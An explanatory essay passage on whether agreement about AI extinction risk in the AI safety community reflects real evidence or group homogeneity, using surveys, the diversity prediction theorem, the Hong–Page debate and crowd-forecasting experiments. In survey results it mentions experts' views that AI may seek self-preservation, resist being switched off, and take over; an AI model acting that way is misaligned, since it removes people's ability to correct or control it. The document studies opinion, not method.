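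If students who later join were already more worried at the start than students with similar traits who don't join, worry came first. If a trait predicts both joining and worry, and also predicts worry among students who never join, the common-cause explanation is better supported. If joiners and non-joiners start out equally worried and only the joiners become more so, persuasion is the more likely explanation, although the joiners' worry might have risen anyway. Fellowships with more good applicants than places could test for this by assigning the last places by lottery and following everyone who entered it.

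If membership raised the share of worried people from 10% to 20%, such a study would need about 200 answers from each group at the end to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect. About three-quarters of the people in the 2022 panel did not reappear in 2024, and with similar losses, researchers would have to start with about 800 people in each group.

They would also need to find out whether members are persuaded by arguments or by friends and jobs. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, including safety researchers, academics and people in industry, partly to measure how exposure to different safety arguments shifts their views. This method could help because an academic who reads an argument in a survey doesn't gain friends or a salary by accepting it. If reading the arguments changed outsiders' views about as much as joining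 the community changes new members' views, social pressure would explain little of the new members' change.

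## How much do members disagree about AI risk?

Members of the AI safety community disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe from AI. In a February 2026 survey of the field's leaders, estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. If members' similarity had narrowed their views, these estimates should be closer together. Members agree more on the assumptions behind the estimates, though less completely than critics suggest.

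### How far apart are the estimates?

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. Before the 2026 summit, the organisers surveyed the guests, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%. Nine people gave 70% or more.

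Some of this spread comes from the question's wording. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Two people who expect the same future could therefore give different numbers. The question also covered every cause of catastrophe, and one respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

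The 2024 LessWrong census asked the site's readers a similar question, about a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of humanity. Both surveys also asked about dates. The summit's organisers asked when there would be a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI that can do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The census asked for the year of the "Singularity", when technology, usually AI, starts to advance too fast for people to follow. A quarter of respondents answered below the lower quartile in the table and a quarter above the upper one.

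| Group | Question | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit guests, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 14% | 25% | 50% |
| LessWrong readers, 2024 | Catastrophe killing over 90% of people before 2100 | 10% | 30% | 65% |
| Summit guests, 2026 | Year by which AGI is as likely as not | 2031 | 2033 | 2036 |
| LessWrong readers, 2024 | Year of the Singularity | 2032 | 2040 | 2060 |

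The readers disagree more than the leaders do on both subjects. Their figures on catastrophe may be slightly too spread out, because the question as first posted contained two negatives and some people may have answered it backwards. The census organiser also dropped a few answers that put the Singularity in the past or after the year 3000. Since 2022 the lower quartile for the Singularity has moved earlier while the upper one has hardly changed, so readers' forecasts have become more spread out during a period of rapid progress in AI. The organiser had expected them to converge, as forecasts should when an event gets closer.

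The leaders' dates, by contrast, are close together. Half fall within a five-year span, and the full range is 2027 to 2045. Individual forecasters are often far less certain. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who work on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, gave 10th-to-90th-percentile ranges for the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Kokotajlo's range was 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's was 2028 to 2165. If people this uncertain each worked out a date alone, their best guesses would probably span more than a few years. The leaders may be relying on the same evidence or on each other's views. That evidence could still be good. People with similar best guesses can also differ greatly about how late AGI might come, which a survey of medians doesn't show.

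Leaders who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of the risk of catastrophe, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in when they expected AGI account for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates.

### Agreement among invited guests

The leaders also rated whether people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to particular problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). They agreed most about AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize power, perhaps permanently. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for this problem, and the mean was +0.78. For takeover by misaligned AI, the scenario the community has traditionally put first, the mean was −0.14. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards directing more resources to misaligned AI, while those who expected AGI later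 leaned clearly towards directing fewer.

One commenter on the EA Forum objected to calling this the view of the field's leaders. According to the commenter, the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas. Before polling them, the commenter wrote, the organisers had also recommended memos by some of the cluster's most central figures, several of which argued for more attention to AI-enabled takeover. The commenter guessed that the cluster represents about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

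An organiser accepted that the guests were a selected group, as expected at an event about existential risk, and that some had read the memos before answering the survey. But guests' votes soon replaced the organisers' choice of which memos to highlight, and memos about the dangers of aligned AI did well in the voting. The organiser thought many guests had probably answered before reading any memos, but did not have the data to confirm this. In the organiser's view, the survey showed that leaders hold a wide range of opinions.

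Another commenter replied that a focus on existential risk could not explain the selection, because other groups care about it too, including MIRI, the campaigners of Pause AI, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study interactions among many AI systems and institutions, and a cluster around Anthropic. Someone who had attended judged that about half of these were "decently" represented. The second commenter suggested a stricter test, whether the organisers had invited each group's strongest critics of the prevailing view, and expected the summit to do neither well nor badly on it.

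The objection most weakens the survey's clearest agreement, which is support for work on AI-enabled takeover, because memos arguing for that work could easily have raised support for it. The memos are less likely to have narrowed the range of estimates of catastrophe, which is wide anyway. More guests from MIRI, whose best-known figures are very pessimistic, and from academic machine learning would probably have widened the range further.

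The spending question is also ambiguous. As the first commenter pointed out, some guests may have assumed that more money for one problem meant less for another, while others may have wanted spending on every problem to rise. A slightly negative score for misaligned AI can therefore come from people who consider it the greatest danger but think it already gets its fair share of the money.

### Different numbers, shared assumptions

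People who reason the same way about AI risk can still give very different probabilities. Suppose everyone in a group reasons in the same three steps: developers will build AI more capable than people, its aims will differ from what they intended, and nobody will manage to stop it. A member who gives each step a 40% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. A member who gives each step 90% gets about 73%. Their answers differ by a factor of more than ten, though they share a model of the danger. Someone who thinks AI will remain a tool without aims of its own would put the second step near zero. If the group has no such member, its wide range of answers hides the absence of that view.

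People who give the same probability may also disagree about the danger. One person may say 25% because they fear misaligned AI, and another because they fear a dictator with perfectly obedient AI. They would want different laws and different research, but a survey that collects only probabilities would record them as agreeing. A survey's questions can also leave out one of these fears. For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, an earlier survey of people working on long-term AI risk, Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked about two sources of existential risk: too little technical safety research, and AI systems that don't do what the people deploying them intended. Someone worried about obedient AI could only give low answers or explain their view in a caveat. Of about 117 people surveyed, 44 replied, and Bensinger warned that the totals did not capture the caveats many of them added.

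The summit's respondents did agree that the danger is not negligible. None answered below 5%, whereas some outside forecasters have put the chance of extinction from AI this century at less than one in a million. Selection probably explains much of this difference, since the organisers would have had little reason to invite people who think the danger negligible.

McLean's 17 interviews are better evidence about assumptions because the experts described how they expected things to go wrong. However, the interviews took place from March 2023 to February 2024, an earlier period of AI when GPT-4 was the leading model. Seven experts accepted some version of takeover by misaligned AI and two explicitly rejected it. McLean counted only views the experts raised, so the other eight may have held either view or neither.

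Alex Turner was one of the two who rejected it. Turner said the older arguments had pictured AI as a literal-minded genie that misreads requests, but language models usually grasp what people mean from a few words. Turner thought AI might take over only because a person had told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and the chance of a permanent, extreme concentration of wealth and power at about 5%. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems would spread through banking and law without learning to follow social rules, until people stopped trusting the institutions.

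These differences lead to opposite advice. Belrose wanted developers to release more AI models openly so that elites could not keep the technology to themselves, while another interviewee thought the misuse of openly released models was the main existential threat. Seven interviewees wanted governments to regulate AI development and two were unenthusiastic. Three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake, and one supported a pause. Seven interviewees expected the first human-level AI to be much like existing language models, with improvements, and four expected something quite different.

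McLean chose interviewees partly for their variety of opinion, so a random sample of the field would probably have disagreed less. On the other hand, nobody from MIRI was available, and many of the interviewees criticised its views. All the interviewees accepted, at least to some degree, that AI could be an existential risk. The interviews therefore show that people who share this belief can disagree about almost everything that follows from it, but not how many people in AI safety doubt it.

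Finding out which assumptions set safety researchers apart requires comparing them with other experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's survey of AI experts, asked respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. Their answers tended to fall into two clusters. In one, experts saw AI as a tool that people can control, and in the other, as an agent that may resist control. Experts in the first cluster tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, that AI would have no goals of its own, and that people could always turn it off.

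Safety researchers mostly held the second view. They averaged 1.3 on whether people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, while academics averaged 2.9. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, the averages were 1.6 and 3.3. The groups were much closer on whether advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, at 3.7 and 3.4. So they disagreed more about whether people could keep control of AI than about whether AI would seek control.

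They also share a vocabulary, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. According to Field, safety researchers broadly accept the idea, but 63% of all the experts had never come across the term or had only heard of it. The experts who were least worried tended to know least about such concepts. This could be because learning about the concepts makes people more worried, or because people who are already worried are more likely to learn about them.

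The survey reached only ten safety researchers, and their average ratings on the nine statements are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, where Field was also based, and people on one programme may think more alike than safety researchers in general. Even so, a gap of about 1.6 points on a five-point scale is large, and it concerns an assumption that much of the argument for AI takeover risk depends on.

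### Do members know what their colleagues think?

In its two 2024 surveys, AE Studio asked respondents for their own view on a series of statements and then asked them to estimate their community's view. Most alignment researchers did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. They also expected colleagues to see AI capabilities and safety as incompatible goals, though most researchers rejected that idea. They underestimated how hopeful others were about making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives.

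Effective altruists made similar mistakes. About 25% agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus and about 45% disagreed, but they predicted that the community would lean towards agreeing. They also overestimated, by a factor of about 2.5, how many members would pick high intelligence as the quality that most makes a person effective. In general, respondents thought the community fit its stereotype more closely than the survey answers showed.

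Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where people privately doubt a view but believe that most others hold it. It can last for years if those with doubts keep quiet, as Cremer said they did. But the alignment researchers accurately judged which lines of research their colleagues favoured, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and studying their inner workings. This is perhaps because researchers' projects are public, while their doubts about dates may come up only in private.

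AE Studio's method exaggerates some of these errors. If 60% of researchers mildly agree with a statement, a colleague who knows this exactly could still "strongly agree" that the community believes it, and would then seem to have overestimated the support. This effect doesn't explain predictions that got the direction of opinion wrong, as the one about AGI within five years did.

Respondents' predictions may also have been a better guide to their community's views than the survey's sample was. Effective altruists predicted that the movement would rate AI risk among its most promising causes. That is closer to what Rethink Priorities found among highly engaged members than to the ratings AE Studio's respondents gave. No comparable second survey exists for alignment researchers, so the finding about AGI rests on AE Studio's sample alone.

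If the finding is right, members' impressions are poor evidence of consensus. In 2024, many researchers might have sincerely said that everyone in AI safety thought AGI was close, and been wrong.

Misjudging colleagues' views also makes deference more harmful. Four of McLean's interviewees thought that many members rely too much on a few leading thinkers, such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and one of them, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people defer without realising it. Suppose a researcher privately expects AGI in fifteen years, believes that colleagues expect it in five, and compromises by saying ten. If most researchers do this, the next survey will show a consensus around ten years that nobody reached from their own evidence. Survey organisers can reduce the problem by collecting each person's estimate and reasons before anyone has seen the others' estimates or memos.

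## When does variety make a group's judgments more accurate?

Variety improves a group's judgments when newcomers know something relevant and make different mistakes from the people already there. Newcomers who make the same mistakes add almost nothing, and those who make much larger ones can make the group's judgments worse. Critics of homogeneity often cite research on group judgment, which supports this narrower claim better than the general claim that diverse groups do better.

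### The diversity prediction theorem

Suppose several people estimate the same number and someone averages their answers. The social scientist Scott Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, gave the name "diversity prediction theorem" to a rule about the error of that average:

group error = average individual error − variance

Group error is the squared distance between the group's average estimate and the truth. Average individual error is the mean squared distance between the members' estimates and the truth. Variance, which Page calls prediction diversity, is the mean squared distance between the members' estimates and the group's average.

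To prove this, let t be the truth, x one person's estimate and c the group's average estimate. The person's error, x − t, is the sum of x − c and c − t, so its square is (x − c)² + 2(x − c)(c − t) + (c − t)². Averaging this over the group removes the middle term, because the differences between the estimates and their average add up to zero. The average individual error therefore equals the variance plus the group error, which is the theorem rearranged.

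Variance is never negative, so the group's squared error can't exceed the average of its members' squared errors. Page's example is the 2005 draft, in which American football clubs took turns picking new players. Seven analysts predicted when each of twelve leading players would be picked. Their average squared error was 137.3 and the variance of their predictions was 102.9, so the group's squared error was 34.4, compared with 75 for the best single analyst. Page points out that the group's average prediction won't always beat its best member's.

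The theorem also explains how a group of worse judges can be more accurate together than a group of better ones. In the table, four groups of three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 5.

| Estimates | Group's average | Average individual error | Variance | Group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 25, 30 | 25 | 416.7 | 16.7 | 400 |
| 0, 20, 40 | 20 | 491.7 | 266.7 | 225 |
| 10, 25, 40 | 25 | 550.0 | 150.0 | 400 |
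| 15, 25, 50 | 30 | 841.7 | 216.7 | 625 |

The people who answered 0, 20 and 40 are worse judges on average than those who answered 20, 25 and 30. Their average individual error is 75 higher, but their variance is 250 higher, so their error as a group is 175 lower. One of them guessed too low, which partly cancels the two guesses that were too high.

The last two groups are also more varied than the first, but they are no more accurate. Estimates of 10, 25 and 40 are more spread out than 20, 25 and 30 but have the same average, 25, so the extra variance and the extra individual error cancel exactly. With 15, 25 and 50, the extra individual error is larger than the extra variance, and the group does much worse. Variety helps only when it adds more variance than individual error, that is, when it moves the group's average closer to the truth.

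Page wrote that diversity "matters just as much as individual ability" in prediction. In *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), Álvaro Romaniega objects that the two are not independent, because changing anyone's estimate usually changes both. Group error also cannot exceed average individual error, so making members accurate enough guarantees an accurate group. Increasing the variance does not guarantee this, and eventually raises average individual error. In one of Romaniega's examples, variance more than triples and the group's error becomes over forty times larger. Romaniega also quotes a lecture in which Page said that a crowd can go badly wrong only if its diversity is small, but the last row of the table is a counterexample. Page is more careful in *The Diversity Bonus*, and warns there against choosing the most diverse team regardless of accuracy.

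A post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, rejects the idea that the theorem gives people a reason to defer to the average opinion. The theorem depends on squaring the errors. Suppose the truth is 0 and two people answer 0 and 10. If the penalty is the size of the error, their average answer of 5 gets a penalty of 5, which is also the average of their individual penalties. If the penalty is the square root of the error, the average answer gets 2.2 and the individual penalties average 1.6, so averaging the answers makes matters worse. Squaring is a reasonable choice when large errors do much more harm than small ones.

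### When judges share their mistakes

The theorem gives a group's error once somebody knows the right answer. Predicting how much a larger group will help requires knowing how far its members tend to make the same mistakes. In lecture slides, Page gives the expected squared error of the average of n people:

expected group error = bias² + variance ÷ n + covariance × (n − 1) ÷ n

Bias is how far, and in which direction, the members' answers are wrong on average. Variance here measures how much one person's answers scatter around that shared tendency, and covariance how much two people's answers scatter in the same direction. As the group grows, the variance term shrinks towards zero, the bias stays the same, and the covariance term is never smaller than it is for a group of two.

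If everyone's answers scatter equally, the covariance is the variance multiplied by r, the correlation between two members' errors. A correlation of 0 means that one person's mistakes are no guide to another's, and a correlation of 1 means they are the same. The last two terms then combine into variance × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. Independent judges would do as well if there were this many of them:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

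If the errors of the 59 leaders in the 2026 summit survey had a correlation of 0.3, the leaders would be equivalent to about three independent judges (59 ÷ 18.4). With a correlation of 0.1 they would be equivalent to about nine, and with 0.5 about two. Nobody has measured the true correlation.

Inviting more people of the same kind would barely help. At a correlation of 0.3, even a million guests would be equivalent to only 3.3 independent judges. Adding one equally skilled outsider whose errors are uncorrelated with theirs would raise the effective number from 3.2 to 4.2 if the organisers gave the outsider's answer about a quarter of the total weight. If they weighted all sixty guests equally, the number would rise only to 3.3. A homogeneous group can therefore invite a few dissenters and gain almost nothing if it gives everyone's answer equal weight.

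The effective number also leaves out bias. If all 59 leaders overrate or underrate the danger because they learned about it from the same books, adding similar people won't remove the mistake. An outsider reduces the bias only if their own answers are biased in the other direction or less biased.

### Can variety beat ability?

People don't always pool their judgments by averaging them. Engineers designing an engine, for example, try out options and improve on each other's attempts. *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004) uses a computer model of this kind of work, and advocates of diversity have cited it widely.

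The model has 2,000 positions in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A problem solver looks for a high value using three fixed jumps of 1 to 12 places, such as 1, 4 and 11. The solver takes any jump that reaches a higher value and stops when none of the three does. In a group, solvers take turns, each starting where the previous one stopped, until none of them can reach a higher value.

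Hong and Page ranked the 1,320 possible solvers by their average individual results, then compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten chosen at random. Over 50 trials, the best solvers' team reached an average value of 92.56 and the random team 94.53. When jumps could be up to 20 places long, the random team's lead grew, with an average of 96.08 to the other team's 93.52. The solvers that did best on a given circle tended to use the same jumps, so they got stuck in the same places.

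Hong and Page summed this up as "diversity trumps ability" and added a theorem to explain it. The theorem assumes that solvers never move to a worse solution, that none of them always finds the best one, and that for every solution short of the best, some solver can find an improvement. It also assumes that one solver is better on average than each of the others. Under these conditions, a large enough team chosen at random will outperform a team of the same size made up of the best individuals from a much larger pool.

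The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. The theorem fails if two solutions can have the same value, because a solver can then move between them without improving. If ties are excluded, it just compares everyone with one person.

Thompson explains this with a die that has one face for each of six kinds of solver. A team chosen by 50 throws almost certainly includes every kind, so by assumption it always finds the best solution. If the die is instead thrown 10,000 times and only the 50 best solvers are kept, they will almost certainly all be copies of the single best kind. Together they do no better than one copy, which sometimes fails. The random team wins because the best team consists of clones. Real job applicants are not copies of one another, so 50 of them would not all get stuck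 in exactly the same place.

Page replied that exact ties have zero probability when values are random (the full reply is in The College Fix's *Mathematicians refute oft-cited ‘diversity trumps ability’ study*). Page accepted that the theorem's conditions were strong, since they had to ensure that the random team always won, and wrote that one could equally find conditions under which ability beats diversity. Page thinks the simulation matters because the random team usually won in it even though the theorem's conditions did not hold. Romaniega answered that ties are common in practice because people often can't distinguish two options of nearly equal value. The theorem still holds if some solver can always find a strict improvement, but Romaniega thinks this amounts to assuming that someone more able is always available.

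Thompson also criticised the simulation, arguing that the random team succeeded because of randomness, not diversity. When Thompson built teams with the highest possible diversity by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than a typical random team. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) traced this result to a fault in the measure, which compares jumps position by position. Solvers with the jumps 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 therefore count as completely different, although they use the same three numbers. In the 2019 study, teams built to cover as many different jumps as possible clearly beat random teams. Grim and colleagues also repeated the original experiment on 1,000 circles, and the random team won on 97.6% of them. Thompson's objection to the theorem is strong, but this work largely answers the objection about randomness.

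Grim and colleagues found a different weakness in the model's measure of ability. Because the values are random, a solver that does well on one circle is no more likely to do well on the next, so its success is closer to luck than expertise. An expert on fuel efficiency should judge next year's cars well, not only this year's. To represent this kind of expertise, they made values change gradually along parts of the circle, so that nearby positions had similar values and skill carried over to new problems. Once the random values were more than about four places apart on average, the team of best individuals beat the random team by a small margin. Random teams did better again when solvers could choose from a wider range of jumps. As a rough rule, the best individuals won when the longest possible jump was less than three times the average gap between random values.

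Romaniega went further and proved an "ability trumps diversity" theorem. It assumes that nobody in the able group ever makes a solution worse, that one member of the diverse group sometimes does, and that a group stops if one member reverses another's change. But for any case its members do not already know how to solve, the able group must still include someone who can improve the solution. So both theorems depend on members having complementary skills, though they differ in their other assumptions.

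The result supports a more modest claim than the slogan. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson reads it as showing that choosing the best individuals need not produce the best team, a point that is easy to forget when thinking of a relay race. In later slides, Page (2021) cites work by Jon Kleinberg and Maithra Raghu, who found that for some kinds of task no test of individuals can identify a nearly optimal team. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2021), in *The diversity-ability trade-off in scientific problem solving*, thought the original model represented problem solving too crudely to weigh diversity against ability, and built a version that gives ability a larger role. In that version, diversity generally outweighed ability when a problem had several parts and people could divide the work.

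The Hong–Page theorem doesn't apply to yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (Weymark, 2015) shows that the theorem's conditions can't all hold when there are only two options. The conditions require that some solver can move from the wrong option to the right one. Since solvers never move to a worse option, that solver always ends up with the right answer, but the conditions also require that no solver always does.

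In 2025 Hong and Page published a model of people who judge from simplified signals, and worked out how accurate a majority vote among them could be. Hein Duijf, in *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, models people as consulting sources of varying reliability before they vote or share evidence. A vote among three people shows why a group needs sources that are both different and informative. If each person consults a separate source that is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. If two of them share a source, that source decides every vote, and the majority is right only 70% of the time. The result is also 70% if all three have separate sources but one source is no better than a coin toss.

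Duijf also allows for double counting, in which evidence gains weight because several people mention it. People who have read the same essays can easily make this mistake by treating three repetitions of one argument as three separate arguments.

### Experiments on crowds

Models don't show how real people behave when they see each other's answers. Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested this on 144 students in Zurich in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). In groups of twelve, the students answered factual questions on topics such as Swiss geography and crime. They gave five estimates for each question and earned money for accuracy. Between estimates, some saw the group's average, some saw everyone's answers, and some saw neither.

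Students who saw others' answers moved closer together and became more confident, but their combined estimate did not become noticeably more accurate. Under the diversity prediction theorem, when people's answers converge but their average stays the same, variance and average individual error fall by the same amount, so the group's error does not change. Members of such a group may see their shrinking disagreements as a sign of progress.

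Later experiments found that social influence can help. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola, in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017), recruited 1,360 people online and let them revise their estimates after seeing other people's. In networks where everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average moved closer to the truth. The people who were most wrong changed their answers most, so the more accurate ones had more influence. In networks built around one central person, the group moved towards that person's answer, so its accuracy depended on whether that answer was on the same side of the group's original average as the truth.

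This comparison is relevant to the complaint that members of the AI safety community defer too much to a few leading thinkers. Exchanging views can improve a group's estimates even when its members strongly influence each other, but if the group follows one person, its accuracy depends on how accurate that person is.

Discussion may improve a group's accuracy more than exchanging numbers does. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018), Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked general-knowledge questions of 5,180 people at a live event in Buenos Aires. People answered alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers. Group members could explain how they had reached an estimate, so others could tell a good reason from a guess.

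What people choose to share also matters. Heterodox Academy, which campaigns for viewpoint diversity in universities, describes a computer simulation of teams whose members each held some information that nobody else had. Teams with more of this unshared information reached better decisions faster. Teams whose members shared only information that agreed with what their colleagues had did badly on every measure. This is only a simulation, and the organisation has a stake in the result, but it fits Cremer's complaint that doubters keep quiet.

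### Experiments on teams

Hong and Page's model concerns functional diversity, meaning differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions. Critics of the AI safety community often start with identity diversity, or demographic differences. Page argues that the two often go together, because people's methods come from their training and experience, and identity affects both. Hong and Page also warned that teams with diverse identities often have more conflict, poorer communication and less trust, which can cancel the benefit.

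Studies of real teams find small effects. A meta-analysis by Suzanne Bell and colleagues, *Getting specific about demographic diversity variable and team performance relationships* (2011), found that teams whose members had different job functions performed slightly better, especially in design and product development. Differences in race and sex were associated with slightly worse performance, and differences in age were unrelated to performance.

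A much larger meta-analysis by Lukas Wallrich and colleagues, *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (2024), drew on 2,638 results from 615 reports. Demographic, job-related and cognitive diversity each correlated positively with performance on average, but every average correlation was below 0.1, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in performance between teams. The relationship was somewhat stronger for complex tasks and for work that required creativity.

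These results give little support to *Doing EA Better*'s claim, drawn from research on collective intelligence, that variety is one of the main predictors of a group's success. But they don't refute it for every setting. Many of the studies measured a team's output or a manager's rating of it, and few measured the accuracy of its beliefs. Most also compared existing teams, which organisations don't assemble at random. A firm may put its most varied team on its hardest problem, which would make variety look less useful than it is.

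Forecasting is closer to what the AI safety community does when it estimates risk. In a tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011, thousands of volunteers put probabilities on world events that would be settled within months. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in teams that shared information and debated their reasons (*Psychological strategies for winning a geopolitical forecasting tournament*, 2014). The teams were more accurate. In the first year they were 23% more accurate on average, according to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015).

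The organisers also put the top 2% of that year's forecasters, the superforecasters, in teams together, and these teams were the most accurate of all. That result fits Grim and colleagues' revised model, in which the best individuals make the best team when their skill carries over to new problems. The experiment compared teams with individuals, and strong forecasters with ordinary ones, so it shows the value of sharing reasons and of proven ability. It does not show the value of variety itself, because it did not compare varied teams with uniform teams of equal skill.

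### What carries over to AI risk?

In nearly all these experiments, somebody could check the answers. Forecasts of AI catastrophe can't be checked in this way, which limits how useful the mathematics is here.

The average estimate among the 59 leaders was 34%. If the organisers added 59 outsiders who averaged 2%, the overall average would fall to 18%. Forecasters often score a probability by its squared distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

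| Estimate | Error if no catastrophe happens | Error if one happens |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders alone, 34% | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Outsiders alone, 2% | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Both together, 18% | 0.03 | 0.67 |

Adding the outsiders will have improved the leaders' estimate if no catastrophe happens and worsened it if one does. The diversity prediction theorem holds in both cases, so the organisers can't use it to find out which one they are in.

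Averaging the two groups' estimates helps a person who has no idea which group to trust. The combined estimate always has a smaller error than the average of the two groups' errors, so on average it beats choosing one group by coin toss. Someone with good reason to think that the leaders know more, or that the way they were selected has biased them, would do better to weight the groups unequally. Those weights depend on which group is more likely to be right, which can't be determined by measuring the variety in a group.

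The effective number is also hard to estimate for AI catastrophe, because measuring the correlation between people's errors requires many questions with known answers, and a catastrophe would provide at most one. Researchers could instead use forecasts that will resolve sooner, such as when AI will pass a particular test or how much companies will spend on it. The forecasting tournament on existential risk, which included outsiders as well as specialists, asked short-term questions partly for this reason. A group that makes the same errors about next year's AI systems probably also shares errors about the longer term. But people whose short-term errors are independent could still all rely on one theory about extinction, because there is much less evidence about it.

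Scarce feedback also makes it hard to tell who is skilled. Tournament organisers could identify superforecasters because hundreds of questions had resolved. No one has a record of correctly predicting AI catastrophes, so neither members of the community nor their critics can cite one as evidence of expertise. People may instead rely on a reputation for intelligence, which Cremer said members prize. Those who choose colleagues that way may end up with something like Hong and Page's best solvers, whose skill was mostly a fit to one particular circle of numbers.

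Variety without relevant knowledge would not solve this. Page's conditions require every member to be competent at the problem, and Page remarks that a group of anthropologists and economists let loose in a physics laboratory won't produce cold fusion. In another of Page's examples, a car company's engineers would be poor at predicting which models will sell but good at predicting which will last. Estimates of AI risk also depend on several questions that call for different expertise. Machine-learning researchers know most about whether developers can build systems more capable than people. People who have worked in regulation, the armed forces or industrial safety also have relevant knowledge about whether governments and companies would notice a dangerous system and stop it. Surveys of the community find many more people from computing than from such fields, so people from those fields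 have a clear way to improve the estimates.

The case for variety is probably stronger for research on how to make AI safe than for estimates of the danger. Safety researchers are searching among many possible methods, can build on each other's work, and can test some of their results on existing systems. Their work also has several parts, and diverse groups generally did better on tasks of that kind in Reijula and Kuorikoski's model.

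But Hong and Page assume that everyone recognises an improvement when they see one, and this often fails in AI safety. If a technique makes chatbots follow instructions more reliably, one researcher may see it as progress on alignment, while another may think it hides the problem and speeds up the development of dangerous systems. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity*, a philosophy of science paper, criticises models of collective research for usually assuming that scientists with the same evidence will agree on the value of each approach. When they disagree, a varied group may not be able to pass work from one member to the next as Hong and Page's solvers do, but it may still be better at finding faults in work that a like-minded group would accept.

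The Zurich researchers could tell that their students' growing confidence was misplaced only because they knew the right answers. Organisers of meetings on AI risk don't know the right answers to their own questions, but they could record each guest's estimate before and after the discussions. If the estimates moved closer together and the guests became more confident without being able to name any new evidence, that would be a reason to distrust the agreement.

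## Do consequentialist ethics lead people to put AI extinction risk first?

Consequentialists have a strong argument for putting extinction first, because extinction would prevent all future lives as well as ending present ones. But people who consider only those alive today can reach the same priority if they think the risk is high and money can reduce it. Many consequentialists in the community also reject the argument from future lives. Shared ethics therefore explains only part of the community's focus on AI.

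### How many members are consequentialists?

In the 2024 LessWrong census, 61.8% of the 267 people who answered the question leaned toward consequentialism. Another 14.6% leaned toward virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses, and 7.9% toward deontology, which judges acts by whether they respect duties and rights. The rest chose "other" or gave no answer. *2022 Survey Results* reported almost the same consequentialist share, 61.7%.

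The latest figure for the share of effective altruists who are consequentialists is still the 81% from 2019. Neil Dullaghan reported in *EA Survey 2019 Series* (2019) that most of these consequentialists were utilitarians. In 2015 the share was 69%, according to *EA Survey 2017 Series Community Demographics*, but a further 22% had no opinion or did not know the terms. Of those who picked a theory in 2015, about 90% picked a form of consequentialism. The 2019 question had four set answers, so the apparent rise may only mean that people without an opinion had less opportunity to say so. When a reader asked for definitions, Dullaghan would not guess how respondents had understood the terms. Some may have meant only that they want to do as much good as possible.

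Professional philosophers are much more divided than LessWrong census respondents. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from a 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers, 30.6% leaned towards consequentialism, 32.1% towards deontology and 37.0% towards virtue ethics. Respondents could choose several answers, and only 21.4% chose consequentialism alone. Among people who chose exactly one of the three theories, which is a fairer comparison, about 32% of philosophers and 73% of LessWrong respondents were consequentialists.

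### The argument from future people

Longtermists argue that people matter equally whenever they live, and that if humanity survives, far more people will probably live in the future than are alive now. Extinction would prevent all those lives, so even a tiny cut in its probability saves an enormous number of lives in expectation (on average over the possible outcomes). Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, summarise the argument as showing that reducing extinction risks from technology does vastly more expected good in the far future than anyone could do within the next hundred years.

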